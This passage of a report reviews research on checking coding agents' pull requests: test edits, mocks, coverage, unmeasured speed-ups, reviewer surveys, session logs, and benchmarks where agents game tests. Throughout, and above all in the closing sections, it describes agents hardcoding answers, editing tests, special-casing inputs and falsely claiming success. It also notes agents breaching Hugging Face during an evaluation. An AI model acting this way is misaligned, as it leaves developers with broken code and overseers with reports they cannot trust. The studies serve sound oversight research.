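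The study reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If p_A is the share of agent PRs that change tests and p_H the share of human PRs, then

OR = [p_A / (1 − p_A)] / [p_H / (1 − p_H)].

Among PRs that change 50 lines in a typical repository, 56.4% of agent PRs and 43.8% of human PRs change test code. The odds are 1.29 for agent PRs and 0.78 for human PRs, so the odds ratio is about 1.65. Agent PRs change tests about 29% more often, not 65%, because the ratio compares odds rather than percentages. An odds ratio above 1 means that agent PRs do something more often than human PRs, and a ratio below 1 means less often.

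When the researchers pooled all the PRs, the difference almost disappeared, with 60.1% of agent PRs and 59.4% of human ones changing tests. Pooling is misleading here because agents did more of their work in projects that test less. Suppose two projects have 1,000 PRs each. In the first, people change tests in 80% of their PRs and agents in 90%. In the second, the figures are 20% and 30%. If people open 900 of the first project's PRs and agents open 900 of the second's, with the other group opening the rest, the pooled figures are 74% for people and 36% for agents, although agents changed tests more often in both projects. The researchers therefore compared PRs within each repository and adjusted for the number of changed lines.

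| What the PR does | PRs that change only tests | Tests that call code changed in the same PR | Other tests in PRs that also change the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a test | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.58 |
| Modifies a test | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Deletes a test | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

In a typical repository, 100 agent PRs include about 7 to 10 more that add a test than 100 human PRs do, 5 to 8 fewer that modify one, and 1 to 4 fewer that delete one. These are averages, and the researchers estimate that in roughly three out of ten repositories, agents modify tests more often than people do.

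The gap in deletions between agents and people is smallest for tests that call code changed in the same PR. Anyone who removes a function has to remove its tests too, so the researchers suggest that agents delete tests mainly when a change forces them to, and do less optional tidying than people. They also cite a 2012 study by Pinto and colleagues in which developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the tested code no longer existed. So a deleted test is weak evidence of tampering by itself.

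### What the counts say about tampering

These figures make it unlikely that agents' merged PRs routinely delete or rewrite tests to get the test suite to pass. Agent PRs also changed assertions about as often as human PRs did. They removed or rewrote an assertion in 14.0% of the tests they modified, compared with 13.9% for human PRs (95% interval for the difference, −1.8 to +1.9 percentage points). If agents and people make legitimate rewrites equally often, tampering by agents could add at most about two cases per hundred modified tests. But agents may well make fewer legitimate rewrites, because they seem to do less maintenance, in which case there could be more tampering.

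The researchers also counted tests that had a check of their own before the PR and none afterwards. This happened to 458 of the tests that agent PRs modified (0.79%) and 1,658 of those that human PRs modified (0.49%). Most of the cases came from a few projects. Agents removed all of a test's checks clearly more often than people did in seven repositories, and clearly less often in none. The researchers did not inspect the cases, and some of the PRs may only have moved the checks into a shared helper function. They conclude that the data don't show whether agents weaken tests more often than people do.

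The study can't rule out tampering, partly because it includes only merged PRs. A reviewer may have closed the PR or had a deleted test restored, or the developer who ran the agent may have discarded the patch before anyone else saw it. The median agent PR was merged 0.6 hours after it opened, compared with 9.7 hours for human PRs, so reviewers often had little time to intervene, and the developers who ran the agents may have done more of the filtering.

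*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) partly checks this, because its sample of 1,262 performance fixes by agents includes rejected and open PRs as well as merged ones. Of the 472 fixes that changed tests, only three removed any, so maintainers can't have rejected many PRs that deleted tests. But agents have less reason to tamper with tests when fixing performance, since the existing tests normally pass before the work starts.

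An edit count also doesn't show why a test was edited. Many projects store a program's expected output in "golden files" and regenerate them when the output is supposed to change. In one PR to the mochi compiler, Codex made the program emit more specialised instructions, and the only test change was to rename instructions in six golden files. Regenerating the files would have made the tests pass even if the new output had been wrong. About 30% of the fixes that changed tests adapted existing ones.

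Agents can game tests without editing existing ones. The special-case patch for the leap-day bug came with a new test, so a count like this one would include it among the PRs that add tests. The low rates of editing and deletion also don't contradict the controlled experiments in which researchers provoked tampering, since the tasks in those experiments may be impossible to pass without cheating.

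### Tests that still pass but no longer check the change

Agents' lower rate of modifying tests may itself be a problem. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of €50 or more, and its tests check that a €60 order ships free and a €10 order doesn't. If the shop lowers the limit to €40, both tests will still pass even if the program goes on charging for delivery on a €45 order. Somebody has to realise that the tests need a new case, because the CI results won't show that one is missing.

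Coding agents seem to be weak at updating tests that still pass after the code's behaviour changes. *Testing with Coding Agents* reports that Shang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode on a benchmark of test maintenance. The agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the updated behaviour. Shang and colleagues say this is because the agents run the tests and respond to failures, so a test that keeps passing doesn't prompt them to update it.

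This benchmark result fits the lower rate of test modification in real projects but doesn't establish the cause. Agents may find it harder to modify a test because they need to know what it was meant to check, whereas a new test requires knowledge of the current change. Developers may also tell agents to add tests without mentioning old ones, or give them tasks that call for new tests. If the pattern continues, outdated tests could build up and people would have to do more of the maintenance, though nobody has yet shown this by following projects over time.

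### Mocks in place of real components

A test can also miss a fault because it never runs the component where the fault would appear. Programs depend on components, such as databases and payment services, that are awkward to use in a test, so developers often replace them with mocks, which are stand-ins that return whatever the test's author specified. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but a test that uses them is only as reliable as its author's understanding of the real component. If the mock returns "declined" for a failed payment and the real service returns "refused", the test can pass while the program mishandles every failed payment.

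*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined about 1.25 million commits (saved sets of edits) made in 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. The researchers identified added mocks by searching the test code for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". Of 100 flagged commits they checked, 94 did add mocks.

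Within repositories, the gap was larger where agents had made more commits. In the 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 27% for agents and 24% for other commits, an effect Hora and Robbes call negligible. In the 179 repositories with more agent commits, the medians were 36% and 28%, a small effect. Neither comparison adjusts for commit size, and a larger commit has more chances to include a mock.

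The Java study compared individual tests of the same length and detected no difference in how often they create mocks, but the odds for agents' tests could be anywhere from 39% lower to 19% higher. Together, the studies suggest that agents use somewhat more mocks in projects where they do a lot of the work, and not much more elsewhere. The studies don't show how many of the mocks were unnecessary, because that depends on whether the test could reasonably have used the real component.

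Qi and colleagues describe a PR whose test used a mock and was too narrow. In the gitbutler project, every item in a list of branches looked up the user's name and email separately. Copilot added a cache, and its test looked up the name twice and checked that a mock had received only one request. The test shows that the cache works in isolation, but not that a page with many branches makes fewer requests or that the project needs another cache. The maintainer closed the PR within 90 minutes because the project's query system already had a cache.

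### How much of the new code the tests run

CI can't detect a fault in a line that no test runs. *Testing with Coding Agents* ran the test suites before and after 3,619 PRs in the 95 repositories where this was possible. It compared coverage only for PRs that changed both the program and its tests. In those, the full test suite ran 51.3% of the new program lines in agent PRs and 48.1% in human PRs, a difference that could be due to chance. A passing result therefore gives no direct evidence about roughly half of the new lines in either group.

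The tests in an agent's PR often run lines that older tests already ran. Dipongkor and colleagues (2026) measured coverage in agents' Java and Python PRs with and without each PR's changes to the tests. Among PRs that changed both code and tests, only 35.9% of the Java ones and 22.5% of the Python ones had test changes that increased the share of new lines covered. The study looked only at agents' PRs, so people's tests may add just as little coverage.

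In PRs that changed only tests, agents' tests ran 44.5% of the lines in the classes (units of Java code) they reached, while people's ran 55.6%. The gap was widest in small PRs. Only 11 repositories had test-only PRs from both agents and people, so the result needs to be confirmed in a larger sample.

A test can also run a line without checking its result. A test with no assertion fails only if the program stops with an error. Of the tests agents added, 6.4% had no check of their own, compared with 10.6% of the tests people added. Part of this difference may be because people more often put their checks in helper functions. There is no sign in these data that agents fill projects with empty tests.

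### Performance fixes that nobody measured

Ordinary tests are least informative for PRs meant to make a program faster. The program should give the same answers before and after such a change, so the tests pass whether or not it runs faster. Somebody has to time the program to know whether the change worked.

Qi and colleagues found little evidence of this in agents' performance fixes. Among the 1,259 fixes with complete file data, 37% changed a test, but only 11% included a performance test or a benchmark (here, code that times the program without setting a pass mark). The PR text included a measurement for 20% of the fixes that touched several program files and 15% of the rest. Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 13 of the 480 PRs that ended in rejection. Maintainers merged 51% of the fixes with a performance test or benchmark and 58% of those with no test change, a difference that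 could be due to chance.

The team then rebuilt 30 merged fixes that had changed a test, and timed the old and new versions of each. They ran each version 12 times at each of three input sizes. They counted a fix as successful if it was at least 5% faster on the largest input, by a statistically clear margin, and matched any figure the PR claimed.

| Result for 30 merged fixes | Number |
|---|---|
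| Delivered the improvement | 18 |
| Faster, but less than the PR claimed | 3 |
| No clear gain of at least 5% | 6 |
| Slower than before | 3 |

The tests that came with these fixes could not have shown which fixes worked. The PR's tests could run on the old code for 28 of the 30 fixes, and for 17 of those they passed there too. Only two fixes came with tests that failed on the old code for a performance reason. Similarly, in a rejected PR to the build tool rsbuild, Copilot's test allowed 100 milliseconds for a task that the old code finished in about 41 microseconds, so the program could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed.

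Fourteen of the 30 fixes also changed what the program does in ways not mentioned in the PR. In ten of these, the new version failed or gave a different answer on input that the function was meant to handle. A faster search in the java-util library missed a key if the user had added the keys in descending order, a bug the project later fixed. A rate limiter, which is supposed to block clients that send too many requests, let a blocked client through when more than 1,024 clients were active. Both patches passed review, and neither relied on a gamed test.

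Qi and colleagues chose fixes they could build and time without a network or database. This favours small changes whose gains easily vanish, so the share that failed to deliver a speed-up may be higher than among agents' performance fixes in general. The sample still shows that merging a fix is poor evidence that it speeds up the code.

A measurement in the PR description is not reliable evidence either. The team re-ran 23 rejected fixes whose descriptions included one, and the claimed improvement held in only six. This test was rougher than the one for merged fixes, with three runs of each version and inputs mostly made up by an AI agent, so the two results are not comparable.

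### What a diff can and can't show

A reviewer can find some of these problems by reading, but others require running the code.

| Problem | What the diff shows | What a run can add |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted or weakened check | The removed or altered lines | Whether the old test passes on the new program |
| Regenerated expected output | Every changed value, sometimes in hundreds of files | Little, because the new files record whatever the program now does |
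| Mock in place of a real component | The mock | Whether the program works with the real component |
| Outdated test that still passes | Nothing, because nobody edited it | Whether the test fails when someone breaks the new behaviour |
| New code that no test runs | The code, but not the gap | A coverage report that lists the lines |
| Missing speed-up | Occasionally, a mistake that prevents it | The difference in time between the two versions |

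The outdated test is the hardest to notice because the reviewer has to search outside the diff for tests that call the changed code and check whether they still test the right thing. The Java researchers suggest that agents could find and report the existing tests that exercise the changed code, and say whether the agents updated them. This would give the reviewer a list to check, though the list would come from the same agent that changed the code.

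Reviewers can occasionally spot a missing speed-up by reading the code. In the audio library wavesurfer.js, Codex wrote a fix meant to store a sound's frequency data so that zooming would not recompute it. The patch compares the current audio with a saved copy, but no line saves that copy, so the program recomputes the data every time. The project's owner, who had opened the PR, merged the 19-line diff after four minutes without a comment.

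To check most performance claims, someone has to run both versions of the code. Qi and colleagues say their simpler procedure takes no more than 30 minutes per fix once a suitable environment exists. But they could not run seven of the 30 rejected fixes they selected, because three needed a live database and four required building an entire large Rust project.

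## What developers report about the work of checking

GitHub's records rarely show why a reviewer approved, postponed or closed a change. Researchers have asked reviewers directly and have also studied the logs of developers working with agents. But people can misjudge their own working time, as METR's first trial found, and a log shows a fault only if the developer mentions it.

### A survey of 239 reviewers

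Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 code reviewers from 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). Almost half had reviewed code for more than seven years, and 78% had reviewed at least ten agent PRs. An agent PR here means one the reviewer believed was largely AI-written, since reviewers seldom know who produced each line.

The team found email addresses for 516 developers who had commented on PRs in AIDev's repositories and for 3,357 from other established open-source projects. It also advertised the survey on LinkedIn. At most about 7% of the people on the email lists answered, since some replies may have come through LinkedIn. Those who answered may have had stronger opinions about AI-written code, or more trouble with it, than those who didn't.

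Most respondents (78%) said they have had more PRs to review since agent PRs became common in their projects, and 58% described the increase as moderate or significant. About a quarter called low-effort AI-generated PRs from newcomers a major problem, and another 35% called them a minor one.

Respondents also described in their own words how their communication with authors had changed. Of the 195 usable answers, 60% mentioned asking for proof that the code worked, such as logs or tests of unusual cases, and 38% mentioned having to work out what the change was for and how it fitted the project. More than a quarter described reviews that had become blunter and less like teaching.

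### When passing CI is enough

Rahman and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed CI. Respondents answered for eight kinds of change, first when written by a human and then when written by an AI.

| Kind of change | Likely to accept from a human | Likely to accept from an AI | Rated the AI's change lower |
|---|---|---|---|
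| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% | 40% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% | 50% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 80% | 62% | 34% |
| Reorganised code, same behaviour | 52% | 20% | 61% |
| Performance | 23% | 12% | 54% |
| Concurrency | 12% | 11% | 49% |
| Complex new feature | 12% | 8% | 40% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% | 17% |

The largest gap was for code that an author had reorganised and promised would behave as before, a promise CI can only partly confirm. For concurrency (code in which several operations run at once), the first two figures are almost equal, yet half the respondents rated the AI's change lower. Few would have accepted either version without an explanation, so most of those who rated the AI's change lower were already reluctant and became more so.

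These gaps probably overstate the effect of AI authorship. The question about AI always came second, which invited a comparison, and its wording stressed the need for a human explanation more strongly. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the differences as upper bounds. They found no sign that the gap depended on a reviewer's experience.

Over 60% of respondents would probably accept an AI's tests for existing behaviour based on a CI pass. This is weak evidence, because a new test passes if it agrees with what the program already does, even if it would also pass on a broken program. One respondent used to skim generated tests but now reviewed them most closely, because they often relied on invented data or checked things that could not fail, while the coverage figures looked perfect.

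### What makes reviewers start, wait or refuse

Only 19% of respondents said they applied the same criteria to every PR before starting a review, whoever wrote it. Two-thirds wanted an agent PR to pass CI or its tests first, and 57% wanted a clear description of its purpose. About 42% looked for evidence that a known person would maintain the code after the merge.

The most common reason for putting off or skipping an agent PR was a vague or generic AI-written description, which 65% chose. About half chose a very large change not broken into parts, and the same share chose missing tests for a change in behaviour. Unfamiliar code with no explanation put off 46%, and failing CI with no attempt at a fix put off 40%. A reviewer can notice most of these problems within a minute or two, before checking whether the code is correct. A subtly wrong patch with a clear description, a modest size and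 new tests would have none of these problems.

Few respondents would refuse a PR outright, even from a newcomer who seemed to have no further interest in the project. Only 13% would close such a PR because it looked like unedited AI output. Before reviewing it, more than half would ask the contributor to show they understood the change, and 38% would ask them to discuss the issue first.

Written project policies are harsher than developers' survey answers. According to Rahman and colleagues, a study of 281 policies found that aggressive closure was the most common countermeasure. Developers may overstate their patience in surveys, or they may become less patient when many pull requests are waiting.

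The evidence reviewers wanted beyond CI depended on the change. Some asked for a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. Others wanted benchmarks for a performance claim, or a plan for undoing a database change if it went wrong. A third of the 171 usable suggestions for team rules were to ask for evidence matched to the type of change.

For newcomers' PRs, 81% of respondents gave a lot of weight to testing evidence beyond "it works for me", 82% to a professional response to the first round of feedback, and only 23% to an active GitHub profile. Rahman and colleagues argue that it is hard to respond well to feedback without understanding the change. That may become less true, because a contributor can pass the reviewer's question to an agent and paste back its answer.

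### Reviewability debt

Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to a reviewer when a pull request looks complete but its purpose, scope, testing or ownership is unclear. They treat this as separate from correctness, since a correct change can still be hard to review. Even an unfinished change can be easy to review if its author explains what it does and what remains uncertain.

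Suppose someone submits a correct fix for the leap-day bug with the description "improves date handling" and then stops replying. The reviewer has to work out which bug it fixes, import a file to reproduce it, find out what else uses the table of month lengths, and decide who will deal with any problems later. If the author had submitted the same code with the file, the results of a test run and a list of affected features, the reviewer could have confirmed most of this quickly instead of having to work it out.

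The term "reviewability debt" comes from technical debt, which means shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Reviewability debt takes up time immediately, through extra checks, repeated questions and delays, and the extra work usually falls on someone other than the person who took the shortcut. One respondent said that review becomes unfair if a pull request "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". In 43% of the 128 usable answers about unequal effort, respondents said that low-effort AI submissions left debugging or testing to them.

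The concept helps explain why checking can take a long time even when the code turns out to be right. But Rahman and colleagues derived it from what respondents wrote, and did not measure how many hours of work the debt creates. Human authors also leave such work to reviewers, as Bacchelli and Bird saw at Microsoft. The survey can't show how much of the debt is new. It does suggest that less of it arises when a trusted person takes responsibility for the agent's work. In about a quarter of the usable answers on communication, respondents said that little changed in such cases, or that review could even be efficient.

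### Surveys of developers in general

Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 developers for a 2026 report. It found that 61% thought AI code often looked correct but was unreliable, and 38% said it took more effort to review than a colleague's code. Only 48% said they always checked AI-generated code before committing it. If the same people answered the questions about reliability and checking, at least 13% of them thought the code was often unreliable but did not always check it.

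Sonar benefits if developers distrust AI-written code, so its choice of questions deserves some caution. The 38% figure is a share of people and doesn't measure how much extra effort they meant. "Checking" could mean anything from glancing at the diff to running the program on new inputs.

In a separate study described by Rahman and colleagues, Afroz and colleagues surveyed 229 open-source practitioners, conducted interviews, and examined the records of 294 repositories. They found growing pressure from AI-generated contributions. Projects merged PRs from one-time contributors about 18% less often than the researchers estimated they would have otherwise. This supports the reports of a heavier load without relying on a vendor, but none of these figures measures the minutes spent per review.

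### How practitioners explain the extra work

Agarwal and colleagues found such inconsistent results in GitHub records that they also examined how practitioners explain the changes in code review. They gathered 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, narrowed these down to discussions of code review from 2025 and 2026, and took a random sample of 3,100. Language models labelled the claims in each document and attached a quotation to every label. The researchers then manually built a causal map with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

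Most accounts start with the amount of code to review. Agents produce code faster than teams can add reviewers, so each reviewer either skims or spends more of the day reviewing. Reviewing for longer is tiring, and tired reviewers also skim. This is consistent with what Hao He and colleagues found at the company they studied, where reviewers' approvals without comment roughly doubled.

Practitioners also describe two opposite reactions to polished code. Some reviewers relax when code looks professional, so they read it less carefully and approve it sooner. Others have seen agents give inconsistent results and read every line with suspicion, which takes longer but finds more faults. To separate such effects, Agarwal and colleagues replaced a single factor called "review rigor" with four: how closely a reviewer reads, how many faults they find, how quickly they work and how skilled they are.

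Another explanation is that nobody can tell the reviewer why the code was written as it was. When a person wrote the code, the reviewer can compare it with what that person meant to do, but with an agent's code the reviewer often has to guess the intention first. This explanation is strongest for PRs from people who submit an agent's work without reading it. Some of Rahman and colleagues' respondents pointed out that a developer who gave the agent careful instructions and studied the result can still answer questions.

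A reviewer who skims learns less about the codebase, which makes the next change harder to judge. Reviewers who concentrate on the overall design and leave the details to automated tools can also lose touch with the code, even if they pay close attention. Some practitioners, however, say that reading agents' code has made them better at spotting subtle bugs.

The map marks three links as contested, two of which concern whether automated review improves the quality and security of code. One source claimed that the review tool CodeRabbit catches about 82% of planted bugs, with 15% false positives. Others complained that automated reviewers comment on style and miss faults that appear only when many people use a program at once. Both could be right, since planted bugs may be easier to detect than faults that depend on how a particular system runs.

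The third disagreement is about whether review policies delay changes. Agarwal and colleagues think this depends on the policy. Requiring human approval for every change adds delay, but requiring it only for risky changes can let routine ones through quickly.

The map shows what practitioners believe about cause and effect, but nobody has tested it as a whole. People who write publicly about AI tend to be early users or to have something to sell, and language models may have written some of the documents. A claim can also appear in hundreds of posts because people repeat each other. The map is most useful as a list of explanations to test, and as a warning against drawing strong conclusions from a single measure such as approval time.

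### Corrections in real coding sessions

Session logs record developers' reactions as they work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories. The developers had installed Entire, a tool that records conversations with coding agents and links them to the resulting commits. The sessions are mostly developers' exchanges with an agent before anyone else reviews the code, so they show part of the checking that pull request records miss.

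In sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted the agent or pushed back against its work on 50.2% of their prompts. Interruptions made up 4.5 percentage points, and the rest were messages that corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken.

The researchers count a message such as "actually, let's do X instead" as a correction even if the agent had done what the user first asked, so this figure doesn't mean that half of the agent's work was faulty. They used a small language model to label the messages. On 100 test messages, it agreed with human judges 79% of the time about whether a message was pushback and 67% of the time about which kind, so the true rate could be some way above or below half.

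A session can also succeed despite frequent corrections. A language model rated the sessions for success and gave 87.5% of them at least 50 out of 100. A developer who corrects an agent six times and ends up with working code has had a successful session, but has also done a lot of checking.

Baumann and colleagues also compared the lines that agents wrote with those that developers committed, and found that about 59% survived. Developers deleted roughly 30% before committing, and the agent itself rewrote most of the rest. In a sample of 100 deletions, 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form. But developers delete code for many reasons, including a change of plan, so the deleted share is not an error rate.

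In the first release of the data, in April 2026, the survival rate was 44%. Agents may have improved since then, but the collection also grew from 205 repositories to 707 and now includes a smaller proportion of Claude Code sessions. Both figures are probably too high, because the tool saves a log only when there is a commit, which leaves out sessions in which the developer abandoned everything the agent wrote.

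Code that survives wasn't necessarily checked carefully either. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65% of its lines survived, compared with 56% where the human and the agent both contributed. An automated scanner also flagged about three times as many new security warnings per thousand lines in commits from the first group. Perhaps developers who leave all the writing to an agent read its work less closely. They may also be working on different kinds of programs. A third of all the new warnings came from a single rule about how projects refer to outside build tools.

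The logs partly match the survey answers. Developers say that AI code often needs correcting, and the logs show that they correct it often, at about the same rate whether or not they write any of the code themselves. But the logs can't show whether developers check the code as carefully as they say, because the conversation doesn't record them silently reading a diff.

### Faulty code and false reports of success

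*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what users objected to in 20,574 sessions. Of these, 5,785 came from the first release of SWE-chat, so the two studies are not independent. A language model searched the sessions for "misalignment", meaning any breakdown that led the developer to correct the agent or complain. A second pass discarded almost half of the cases because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Human judges confirmed 93% of a sample of these.

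| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| It misunderstood what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| It misreported the state of its work | 22.6% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| It misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% |
| It did more than the developer asked | 10.2% |
| It made an error in running commands or tools | 2.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can belong to several categories. Misreporting usually meant claiming success too early. For example, an agent might say that a new button works, and the developer would reply that nothing happens when they click it. Developers complained about such claims more often than about faulty code, so a reviewer has reason to ask for evidence before trusting a statement that the tests passed.

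Faulty code made up 23% of episodes in code editors and 8% in command-line sessions. The two groups used different agents for different tasks, so this doesn't show that command-line agents write better code. The counts also depend on what users notice and choose to say. Command-line users tend to hand over larger jobs and may see less of the code, and people who work in an editor can fix small faults without mentioning them.

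In about 90% of episodes, the developer spent extra effort and lost trust in the agent, but there was no visible damage to the code or the system. Developers seem to have caught many problems before they could do harm. Tang and colleagues saw a problem being solved in only 9% of episodes, and in 91% of those, this happened only after the developer pushed back.

Misreporting grew as a share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but it may not have become more common, because the number of episodes per user message fell over the same period. For example, if episodes fell from 100 to 70 per thousand messages while the share involving misreporting rose from 20% to 25%, false reports would fall from 20 to 17.5 per thousand messages. The growth in share was not statistically significant within either editor or command-line sessions. Some of it may have come from the rising number of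 command-line sessions, in which misreporting was more common throughout.

How common misreporting looks also depends on how it is defined. Tang and colleagues' percentages imply about 18 cases per 100 sessions, although some sessions had several. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by Transluce, an AI research lab, that found agents overselling their success in only 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. The samples differ, and Transluce presumably used a stricter test than whether a user later contradicted the agent.

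### No separate question about test gaming

No question in the published results of Rahman and colleagues' survey separates altered tests or special-casing from ordinary mistakes. Respondents could say that missing tests made them put off a review, but not how often they had found a weakened assertion or an answer copied from a test. Sonar's figure on unreliable code combines all causes of unreliability. Agarwal and colleagues' 26 factors don't include test gaming, though their map does cover the polish that might conceal it.

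Logs could in principle provide the missing detail, but the categories researchers have used so far would split it up. Suppose a developer tells an agent to fix a bug without changing the tests, and the agent weakens an assertion and reports that all the tests pass. If the developer notices, Tang and colleagues' method could record both a broken instruction and a false report. If the agent instead adds a special case for the test input, and the program then fails on another input, the method could record faulty code. It would record nothing in either case if the developer never noticed the problem.

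Even when a developer complains, the conversation may not show why the agent went wrong. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause in about half the cases of misreporting and half the cases of faulty code. If an agent says a feature works, but the developer clicks the button and nothing happens, the developer can't tell whether the agent ran the wrong test, misread the result or never ran anything.

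## How often coding models game tests in controlled evaluations

Surveys and session logs rarely show whether an agent gamed a test or made an honest mistake, so researchers give agents tasks where they can tell the difference. They report gaming rates from zero to more than 90%, and much of that variation comes from the choice of tasks, the instructions and how each team counts gaming.

### Three ways to catch gaming

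One way to measure how often coding models game tests is to set a task whose tests a program can pass only by violating the instructions. Suppose the instructions for the sports club's date parser ask for the real calendar, but a test expects the parser to accept 29/02/2023, a date that doesn't exist. A correct parser fails this test, so an agent whose parser passes must have departed from the instructions, and researchers can tell without reading the code. This method misses failed attempts to cheat, and it doesn't show what the agent does when it could have solved the task honestly.

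Another way to measure gaming is to compare an agent's results on visible and held-out tests. This works on ordinary, solvable tasks, but it also counts honest mistakes, so it suits the broad definition of gaming better than the narrow one. It misses shortcuts that happen to work on the held-out inputs, and tampering by an agent that also wrote a correct program.

Researchers can also inspect the submitted code, usually with a language model as judge and an automatic check for edited test files. The judge can distinguish code that handles the test cases specially from an honest mistake, but only if it detects the special handling. Gabor and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 made no errors as a judge on clearly stated competition problems, though their data contained only 12 confirmed cases of gaming.

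AI judges miss more cheating on larger projects. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested two Claude models as judges on records of sessions in which an agent had certainly cheated. They caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on repairs to real projects. In one missed case, the agent had followed a wrong test against its instructions and explained this as backward compatibility. The researchers could not tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task, and a maintainer who read the same explanation in a PR would be no better able to tell.

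### Tasks with no honest solution

Zhong and colleagues took 349 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard puzzles from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, and had a language model alter the tests to create their benchmark. The "one-off" version changed one expected answer to a wrong one, and the "conflicting" version required two different answers to the same question. They ran the official fix and an empty patch against each altered repair task and discarded the task if either one passed.

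The agents could read and edit the tests, submit their work several times and see which tests had failed. They had strict instructions to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a test that was wrong.

GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off repair tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. In some of the 76%, the agent may have mistaken the wrong test for the real requirement and written ordinary code to meet it, since a single wrong test doesn't contradict the others. That mistake is much harder to make when two tests contradict each other.

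On the conflicting repair tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests, which a reviewer can see in the diff. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote special cases and used subtler ways to make one program satisfy two incompatible demands. These methods are harder to spot because they leave the test files unchanged.

Small changes to the set-up had large effects on the conflicting tasks.

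| Change to the set-up | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions in place of loose ones, puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Same | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Strict instructions in place of loose ones, repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human, repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Same | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions in place of one, repairs | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

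The option to stop reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but the agents solved fewer of the original tasks, which could be solved without cheating. Making the tests read-only preserved most of the agents' performance on those tasks and prevented them from editing the tests, but they could still write code that special-cased the test inputs.

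Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are out of date. The effect of instructions matters more for interpreting later results, because a few sentences in the prompt can make the same model look almost entirely honest or almost entirely dishonest on the same puzzles.

### Sound problems and defective ones

Besides the 145 clearly stated problems, *EvilGenie* contains nine defective ones, which Gabor and colleagues call ambiguous. In some of them, several answers are valid but the tests accept only one. For instance, if a problem asks for any two numbers that add up to ten and the test accepts only 3 and 7, an agent that answers 4 and 6 fails. In other problems, the test data break the problem's own rules.

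| Agent, 2025 | Hardcoded answers on 145 unambiguous problems | Hardcoded answers on 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 22.2% |

The agents hardcoded answers in four of 435 attempts on the unambiguous problems and in nine of 27 on the ambiguous ones, where a program without hardcoded answers could not pass the tests. Nine ambiguous problems are too few for a precise rate, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. Two of Claude's three hardcoded programs on the unambiguous problems failed the visible tests, so CI would have stopped them before review.

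A later version of the study adds newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and finds no clear trend in gaming over time, though the rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. Gabor and colleagues warn that a falling rate on a fixed set of problems may only mean that the models now game harder tasks instead.

### Letting agents report a defective test

If defective tests cause much of the gaming, agents might game less when they can report the defects. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* tests this on the same nine ambiguous problems with eight newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents received a tool for reporting suspected defects to an independent authority, and some received a written policy prohibiting hardcoded answers and edits to the test files. Each model tried each problem five times under every condition,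 for 360 runs per row.

| What the agent received | Runs with gaming |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction in the prompt | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The policy | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

With both measures in place, six of the eight models stopped gaming the tests, and two Gemini models accounted for all 19 remaining cases. The agents solved about half the problems with or without the measures, so they had not simply given up. Of 154 reports, 153 named the real defect.

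The agents raised a concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44% of all 1,800 runs, but did so in their submitted answer in only 12%. A reviewer who receives the patch without the log would miss most of these warnings.

The baseline of 23.6% overstates how often models in general game such tests, because the study screened 14 models and dropped the six that gamed less than 8% of the time. The rate ranged from 2.5% to 77.5% across problems. The prompt told agents that reporting was always better than gaming, so some of the improvement may come from that statement and not from the tool.

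The study counted 193 gaming runs across its four main conditions, but the word "gaming" fits some of them badly. In 70 of them, the agent edited a test file but also submitted a correct program. A developer who found that a test rejected valid answers might well edit it too, and explain why in the PR. The reviewer would still have to check the edit, but the patch would be correct.

The same study found almost no gaming on nine unambiguous problems, a result similar to *EvilGenie*'s. Problems with tasks that cannot be completed as set have also appeared outside coding benchmarks. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among four patterns behind the incident.

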